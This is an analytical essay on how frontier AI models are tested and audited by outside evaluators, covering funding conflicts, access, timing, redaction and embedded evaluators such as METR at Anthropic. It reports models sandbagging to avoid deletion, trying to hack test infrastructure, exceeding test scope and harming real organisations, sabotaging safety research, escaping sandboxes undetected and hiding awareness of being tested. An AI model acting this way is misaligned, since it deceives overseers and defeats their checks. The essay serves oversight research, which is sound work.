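*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that developers conducted 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the technical documents they publish with their models. The same few outside groups appear repeatedly, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help to evaluate. A tester that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that can replace its tester after a bad result can keep looking until it finds a more lenient one.

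A government tester doesn't need the developer's fees. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the British science ministry, tests models from several companies before and after release and publishes many of its results. But it depends on the companies' cooperation. It states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, so a company that disliked its findings could stop inviting it.

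The American arrangement is also voluntary. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

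Testing against the NSA's benchmark could catch a model that is dangerously good at hacking, but the benchmark does not cover biological weapons or loss of control, and the public cannot see the classified results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes involving federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't rely on developers' money. The government had still not published its framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covered and whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban would prevent the UK AI Security Institute from testing them.

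The companies have discussed setting up their own testing body. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. AI companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts. The body would test models for cyber and biological dangers, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could deploy a frontier model in the United States only if it passed.

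Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By mid-September, CNN reported, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing the idea (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). A single body would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient tester. It would also impose the same delay on every participant, which eases the prisoner's dilemma. Its weak point is funding. A fixed levy on all frontier developers would be safer than fees that each company could withdraw.

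Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, has suggested that rival companies, including three or four leading Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them. They also have incentives to exaggerate those faults and to learn trade secrets, so a neutral party would need to check their reports.

Chinese developers currently give outsiders little evidence about the safety of their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested many more in private, but outsiders can't be reassured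 by tests they don't know about.

### Fixing the version, the access and the time

Once the tester is in place, the developer has to decide which version of the model to hand over. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so outsiders may end up testing a version that customers never use. This happened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose final version had substantially different abilities from the early one the UK institute first reviewed. A developer can give testers a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if anything in the files does. Anyone with the fingerprint can then check whether the released model is the one that was tested. Small late changes are normal, so the developer and tester also need to agree in advance on how large a change requires a new test.

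Testers with black-box access can only send the model prompts and study what it does. With white-box access, they can also examine its internal workings. They may need to test the model both with and without its filters. Testing without the filters shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed them or stole the model, and testing with them shows whether they work. If a company provides only the filtered version and it refuses every dangerous request, the testers learn very little about what the model could do without the filters.

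Deeper access is a security risk because a careless or dishonest tester could leak valuable information. The British security think tank RUSI (2026) worked with 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers, to set out the risks of different kinds of access and ways to reduce those risks. A company that refuses deep access on security grounds should therefore be able to name the risk and explain why no precaution would be enough.

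Time is the easiest of these terms to check. Both the American order and Hassabis's proposal give testers at most 30 days but set no minimum, so a developer could comply with either by handing over its model the evening before release. Testers need time to adapt their tests to a new model, run them, read what the model did and investigate anything odd. If the company has already announced a launch date, they will also be under pressure to cut this work short.

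### Drawing out what the model can do

A test can understate a model's ability if the testers don't give the model the tools, instructions or attempts it needs to do its best. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many early evaluations prompted models as a user would prompt a chatbot. Models now work as agents that use software over long tasks, and a test of single questions can miss most of what they can do.

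A model can also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. Testers who looked only at the score would conclude that the model lacked the ability.

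Cheating can make a model's test score too high. An accidental misconfiguration made one of UK AISI's cyber tests impossible to solve. The model tried to get into the institute's testing systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. UK AISI counts cheating attempts with an automated monitor and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. A good test report therefore gives the score and describes how the model got it.

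Realistic tests reveal more but can do harm. Earlier in 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing around 1 October, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring. A developer that promises outside testing should therefore say what it will do if its tester is unavailable. The cautious choice is to wait for that tester or find another equally capable one.

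### Reporting the result

Private evaluators work under whatever terms they can negotiate. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives the evaluator METR's view of Anthropic's assessment of its own models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the review and expects different ones in future.

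Anthropic behaved well here, but the veto still weakens the evidence. Readers see only the reviews a company allows and can't count the ones it blocks. If a developer commissioned ten reviews and vetoed the four worst, the reviewers behind the other six could each truthfully say that the company had removed nothing. The public can correct for this only if it knows how many reviews began. A company could solve much of the problem by announcing each outside test when it starts, so that readers would notice if the report never appeared.

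### Whether companies act on the findings

Testing reduces the danger only if someone acts on what the testers find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026, examines how often companies have visibly done so. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports, dated March 2023 to August 2026, from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

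Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. They found no such response for 154 (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

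Outsiders could trace a proper response to only 25 of the 179 serious problems in the study. Companies may have fixed some of the other 86%, because a developer that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without mentioning who found the flaw, would count as not having responded. Companies have some good reasons for silence, since describing a repair can help attackers, but outsiders can hardly give them credit for repairs they can't see. The study also isn't limited to tests before release, so it doesn't measure how often such a test changed a launch.

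The study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up would make companies act more consistently. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Rubio-Licht interviewed, similarly argues that outside testers can spot a model's faults but cannot change a company's behaviour unless something obliges the company to fix them. Without such an obligation, Bogen fears that testing will become "a checkbox exercise".

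### What a clean result can prove

Suppose that everything goes well. Capable outsiders test the right version of a model 300 times, and it never does anything dangerous. How dangerous could it still be? Let *p* be the chance that the model fails on any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

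(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.01.

If 300 runs produce no failures, the testers can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the testers cannot establish that from 300 runs.

| Independent runs, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
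|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A 1% failure rate might be acceptable for spelling mistakes, but one in a million is too high for attempts to seize control of a data centre if people run the model millions of times. A test of 300 runs would probably miss such rare failures. Even a model that fails once in 10,000 runs has about a 3% chance of failing during the test, yet it would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

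Outside tests are much better at exposing common problems than at establishing that a catastrophic one is absent, because exposing a common problem takes much less evidence. Mythos 5 had nine incidents in 43 runs, which was enough to show that something was wrong and to put its failure rate on that task between roughly one in ten and one in three.

The bound also applies only to situations like the ones in the test. Testing a model on three hundred versions of one coding task gives little evidence about how it would behave if it found a way to copy itself. UK AISI acknowledges that it tests a limited number of scenarios, and it is working on a broader set.

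Evaluators can partly compensate for the rarity of serious failures by testing the situations in which failure seems most likely, and by studying milder forms of the same behaviour that occur often enough to measure. For instance, the UK institute tests whether models sabotage safety research, and it found that Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison shows which model deserves more suspicion, though it doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe.

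A developer can also add a monitor, a second system that watches the model and blocks harmful actions. If the model failed in 1% of runs and the monitor caught 99% of those failures, one run in 10,000 would end in an uncaught failure. That is still 100 in a million, and the estimate assumes that the model's worst actions are as easy to catch as its others. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK institute, gives reason to doubt that assumption. It reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

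In one of the institute's experiments, researchers had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. A pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of runs. When it did try to escape the least protected sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

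### Models that notice the test

The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same in a test as in use, which is becoming harder to defend. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on results the UK institute published in December 2026, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

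A model may consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and even a model that concludes this may behave no differently. In the worst case, though, the model behaves perfectly whenever it has considered the possibility. Only 12 of the 300 clean runs would then provide evidence about how it behaves when it hasn't. Zero failures in 12 runs gives an upper bound of about 22% on the failure rate in those conditions, so the test would rule out very few of the failure rates that matter.

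Evaluators can't tell how often a model recognises a test just by reading what it writes. IAPS cites tests by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 72% and 11% for its predecessor. Models can also solve harder problems than before without writing down their reasoning. The institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without showing any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the previous best model. Apollo Research (2026), a private evaluator, warns that a model able both to deceive and to recognise tests may appear harmless until its release, and that more capable models will probably hide this better.

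Evaluators have several remedies. The most informative is to measure how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, by running the same test once with that awareness suppressed and once with it strengthened. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn described results in which removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour (Hobbhahn, 2025). Ordinary tests would therefore have made those models look safer than they were. Such experiments usually require access to the model's internals or its reasoning, which is a strong argument for giving testers more than black-box access.

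cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, asks Anthropic to publish this kind of comparison. The company examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings and reported that, in 43% of its audit transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. That is the figure readers would need to adjust the other results.

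Another remedy is to observe models in conditions that don't look like a test. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models became more cautious with people who appeared to work for AI companies. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo concludes that testers must find ways to sample a model's behaviour when it thinks nobody is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling real conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both seem right. Samples from real use can show whether the last test's predictions were correct, which helps with the next model, but they come too late to stop the first catastrophic act.

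### Testing before staff use the model

Even a perfect test before public release may come too late, because companies use new models internally first. OpenAI, for example, had not released the models behind the July break-out. Anthropic judged in its August Risk Report that internal use was more likely than customers' use to lead to catastrophe from misalignment that is already known or that appears only in some contexts. The UK institute wrote in October that risks are now emerging earlier, during development.

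Internal use carries risks that a public launch doesn't. Inside the company, a model may write the code for its successor, work on the systems that monitor it, and have access to far more computing power than any customer has. A test scheduled for the month before launch doesn't examine these risks. The American order lets developers ask the government whether a model still under development is covered, but its 30-day window is tied to release.

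The obvious remedy is to test earlier, and Anthropic already does its own review before internal deployment. The start of internal use is harder for outsiders to define than a launch date, because staff may adopt a model gradually, over many versions. A workable rule could require a test before the first version does any AI research outside the testing team, and another after each large gain in ability. The UK institute's sabotage tests suit this stage because they place the model in the role of a coding assistant inside an AI lab.

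### What a strong testing pledge would contain

The simplest improvement to current practice would be to give testers "at least 30 days" instead of "up to 30 days". The period should start when the testers have the final version and all the access they were promised, and restart if the company changes the model beyond an agreed limit. The company might allow an exception for urgent security repairs if the testers check the repaired model afterwards. A shorter test, perhaps of ten days, would come before the model does research inside the company. These numbers are illustrations, and a month could be expensive when rivals release new models every few weeks. The company should also name the testers in its pledge and promise not to replace them during a test.

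The testers should publish their conclusions by a fixed date, whatever they find. They would need to leave out details that could help someone build a weapon, but the report could still state which version they tested, what access they had, how many runs they did, what failures they saw, and how the model's awareness of being tested affected the results. If they saw no failures, they should give an upper bound on the failure rate so that nobody mistakes 300 runs without a failure for proof of safety. The company could correct factual errors but not veto the report.

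Finally, the company should write down before the test which findings would stop a release. For example, it could promise not to release a model if the testers find that it crosses a capability threshold without the required safeguards, or cannot tell whether it does. The company could release the model once the same testers had examined a corrected version and reported that the problem was gone. Because testers make mistakes, the company could appeal to a second tester named in advance, and both reports would be public. A developer that accepted these terms would lose control over some of its launch dates. A careless developer would expect to lose control over many more, so accepting the terms would give outsiders some evidence that a developer is careful.

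## Giving auditors access inside the company

Even a strict test before release examines only the model, not how the company trained it, what staff do with it or how easily someone could steal it. An audit covers the company as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors need deep, secure access to information that the public can't see.

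### What an audit adds to a test

Training records can help explain why a model passed a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when a model scores well on measures of alignment, it is hard to tell whether its training taught it to game them. An auditor with inside access can look for signs of this in the training data and the rules for rewarding the model, which a tester who has only the finished model cannot see.

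An auditor can also find out which unreleased models staff use, what those models have permission to do, and who could copy their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A model that passes every test is still dangerous if an intruder can copy it and remove its safeguards.

Auditors can check whether a company does what it says. If a scaling policy promises that staff will monitor every AI agent working inside the company, an auditor can pick a week at random and ask for the logs. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commissions an outside party about once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether those procedures worked.

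Inside access matters most after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. On 28 July, METR published an outline of the questions that an outside investigation of such an incident should answer and the access it might require. METR also briefly investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the attack.

To prevent a repeat of the attack, a developer needs to know why the agents acted as they did, which is hard to infer from the damage. Hugging Face could study the attack from its own side, but OpenAI held the agents' written reasoning. An outside investigator therefore depends on the company's cooperation when the company has the most reason to refuse. A developer can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to give investigators access.

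### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell how much the auditors had to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
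| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The recommended near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All of this, and that the company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Auditors get more access at each higher level. It can include the model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company allocates its compute and makes decisions, and interviews with staff. To see why the top level is so hard to reach, suppose a developer claims that it has not trained any model above a certain size. At the first level, auditors might read the company's account and question the person who wrote it. At the second, they could compare that account with the compute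 records and interview engineers separately. But a company determined to deceive them could forge the records and coach the engineers. To rule that out, the auditors would need measurements that the company couldn't alter, perhaps from tamper-proof meters on the chips.

A high level means the auditors are confident in their findings, whatever the subject. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. So a company could get an excellent audit of whether its chatbot is addictive, and outsiders would learn almost nothing about extinction risk.

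An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and withdraw it automatically when an assumption no longer holds. Periodic deep reviews would cover things that change slowly, such as safety culture, and a new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review.

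### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to bring evaluators inside the company, beginning with METR, which had already criticised its work in public. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about AI automating research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the report's evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. It also wrote an updated review to reflect Anthropic's planned corrections, but recommended that readers use the original.

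On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whatever other companies did. The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) adds that they would have desks and access badges. They could publish their key findings without editorial control from Anthropic and disclose what access they had or hadn't received.

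Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. This access had begun by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis but can require redactions of some sensitive material, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

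Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish their reasoned conclusions about it. The company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

METR published its first large study from this period on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided some free use of its models. Most of this work came before the October announcement, so the study is only a partial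 trial of the new arrangement.

The study concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

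METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but regards this estimate as very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and causes such as hiring and extra compute for the other 0.2.

### A conclusion with most of its evidence removed

Readers can see only part of the basis for these figures. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material was confidential and could help other companies speed up their own work.

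This is a respectable reason. If Anthropic has found a faster way to improve its models, publishing it could speed up the whole race, which a supporter of pacing should want to avoid. But almost any good evidence about why research is going faster could also help a competitor speed up, so the same reason could justify withholding nearly everything on this subject. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered.

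METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Suppose an auditor examines ten pieces of evidence, seven alarming and three reassuring, and the company redacts the seven. Readers who see only the other three will conclude that all is well. The auditor can correct that impression if it is allowed to give its overall judgement and say that it rests on seven hidden items, but readers then have to trust how it weighed evidence they can't see.

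Readers of the November study are in the second position. They can reasonably believe that a competent outside team looked closely and judged that the pace had roughly doubled, but they can't check that judgement or find out whether another expert would have disagreed. This matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Even the published estimate leaves it uncertain whether the pace met Anthropic's threshold of doubling, because its confidence interval extends well below and well above 2.

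The access exposed one gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it thought privately. In August, the public Risk Report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low.

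A test of the models could not have revealed that discrepancy. Anthropic also let METR publish it, although it was embarrassing. The redactions hid most of the evidence but not the awkward conclusion, so giving METR access inside the company still had a downside for Anthropic.

Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. The science of loss-of-control risk is young, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies also seldom make standardised claims that can be clearly proved or disproved. METR must largely work out the rules as it goes, whereas an accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules. On this view, the evidence should be public because researchers can't develop common standards from private judgements. That is a strong argument against heavy redaction, even if every evaluator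 is honest.

### When Anthropic must have its Risk Reports reviewed

Besides embedding evaluators, Anthropic has a scaling policy that requires a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text and can raise concerns. The Trust can also request a review at any time, though that review may be private.

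Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities and an understanding of how such tests can mislead. They should have reasons to be candid, which excludes a team whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to hire it. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

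Anthropic must give the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, removing only what the law requires it to remove or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights. It then asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, though this is a target, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to hold back any model in the meantime. The reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

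Reviewers must also assess the redactions in the public version of the report. They describe in general terms what Anthropic removed and say whether they accept its reasons, whether it weighed those reasons fairly against the public interest, and whether any redaction bears on their disagreements with the report. METR (2026) had already judged Anthropic's redactions on four criteria when it reviewed a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, and it could compare the public version with the unredacted text.

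Anthropic's announcement of 10 November relied on expected progress and named no model, so whether it made outside review compulsory depends on how one reads the policy. Read literally, the definition of "highly capable" applies to individual models, so the first condition is still unmet. But part of the threshold concerns the company's overall pace of progress rather than any one model. On the literal reading, that part could never lead to a review by itself, although the policy describes the whole threshold as reflecting its definition of highly capable models. A broader reading, under which the pace of progress can meet the condition, makes better sense of the text. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means, so Anthropic can choose the literal reading.

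The duty would in any case apply to a Risk Report, and the next one is due by February 2027, six months after the last. Anthropic could remove the doubt now by promising a full outside review of that report. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, which the policy doesn't allow for a compulsory one. Their review also appeared at least seven weeks after the report, so the 30-day target may be hard to meet.

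### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

Six days after Amodei's pledge, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on how such arrangements should work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks every frontier developer to admit evaluators on five conditions.

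The evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find. METR appears to meet much of this standard, although it receives free tokens. Accenture is a large consulting firm, so anyone judging its independence would want to know what other business it does with Anthropic.

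A company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose where they disagree. Anthropic has made a start by working with three organisations. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak to the company's board without management filtering what they say. Any redaction process should have a time limit and protect only a few interests.

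Those interests include intellectual property, security, privacy and public safety. Anthropic could plausibly describe the secrets it removed from METR's study as intellectual property, so the third condition might have allowed most of the November redactions. A stricter version of the condition would let the company redact technical details but require it to leave a usable summary of what the evidence showed.

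The fourth condition is that evaluators be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and keep their funding even if they reach unflattering conclusions. The last is that they have the same access as highly privileged employees, including candid private conversations with staff. Anthropic's announced terms come close to meeting this last condition. The letter also says that embedded evaluators should add to, not replace, wider public disclosure and access for other researchers.

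### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, citing social ties, money, staffing and authority. The essay appeared four days after the pledge, before the details of METR's access were public, but most of its objections still apply.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges replies that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted. Anthropic addresses conflicts of interest with criteria under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Its scaling policy also bans close personal relationships, which is closer to what Gyges wants, but the ban covers only formal reviews of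 Risk Reports. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest in public, which would be cheap and would resolve much of the concern.

The financial objection is more indirect. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme that received money from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy, used to run Coefficient Giving and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects RAND received the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but concedes this can't be proved. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably survive without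 this grant or Anthropic's tokens.

Despite these ties, METR has found one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate and the wording of another less informative than it should have been. Both times, it still agreed with the company that the risk was low. The risk may really have been low, but a friendly reviewer might have agreed even if it wasn't. METR's record makes deliberate whitewashing unlikely but doesn't show what it would do if it thought Anthropic should stop.

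Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Six people can investigate a well-chosen question, as the November study shows, but they can't follow everything in a company of that size. They have to take samples, and they need someone to tell them which projects exist.

Gyges calls METR's lack of lasting authority the least important objection, but it may be the hardest to answer. METR stays at Anthropic only while Anthropic wants it there, and METR's staff know this. Anthropic's pledge lets evaluators disclose what access they were refused, so expelling METR would become public and damage the company's reputation. That gives METR some protection against sudden expulsion, but less against a slow loss of access, such as Anthropic staff repeatedly postponing meetings. METR can therefore tell the public what it sees, but it can't make Anthropic change anything.

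### Bank supervisors and accountants

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The table compares METR with US bank supervisors and the accountants who audit US-listed companies.

| | Bank supervisor | Auditor of a listed company | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A public agency, often from compulsory fees on banks | The company | METR's own funders, with free tokens from Anthropic |
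| Who appoints | The agency | The board's audit committee | Anthropic |
| Power to compel | A legal right to see records and order changes | Can refuse to approve the accounts, which the company must file | Can publish its conclusions and disclose refusals of access |
| What the public learns | Usually little, because findings are confidential | A short opinion in a standard form | Conclusions, and whatever evidence survives redaction |

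METR's funding arrangement is in some ways the best of the three, since a listed company pays the accountants who judge it. But METR has much less power. A bank can't tell its supervisors to leave, and a listed company that dismisses its accountants must disclose this and find others. Gyges is right that the comparison with banking makes METR look stronger than it is. Bank supervision is also limited as a source of reassurance, though, because the public rarely sees what the supervisors find.

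A developer can copy some of these protections by contract. It can pay in advance through an independent fund, let a body other than management appoint the evaluator, and make the evaluator hard to dismiss, but it can't give a private evaluator a government's legal powers. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants of listed American companies. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

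### What other developers have allowed

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might go rogue. METR tested internal models, with access to the models' written reasoning, and reviewed private evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. It sent each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. METR said it had not had to leave out anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

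That is a much better result for readers than the November study produced, under similar publication terms. The subject probably explains part of the difference, because evidence that agents might misbehave is embarrassing to a company, while rivals can profit from evidence about how it speeds up its research. Outsiders can expect the heaviest redactions on recursive self-improvement, the subject on which they most need evidence.

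METR also lists Amazon among its past partners, and says these companies have provided access and tokens. OpenAI has continued to cooperate since the pilot, and in October METR published a review of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents internally.

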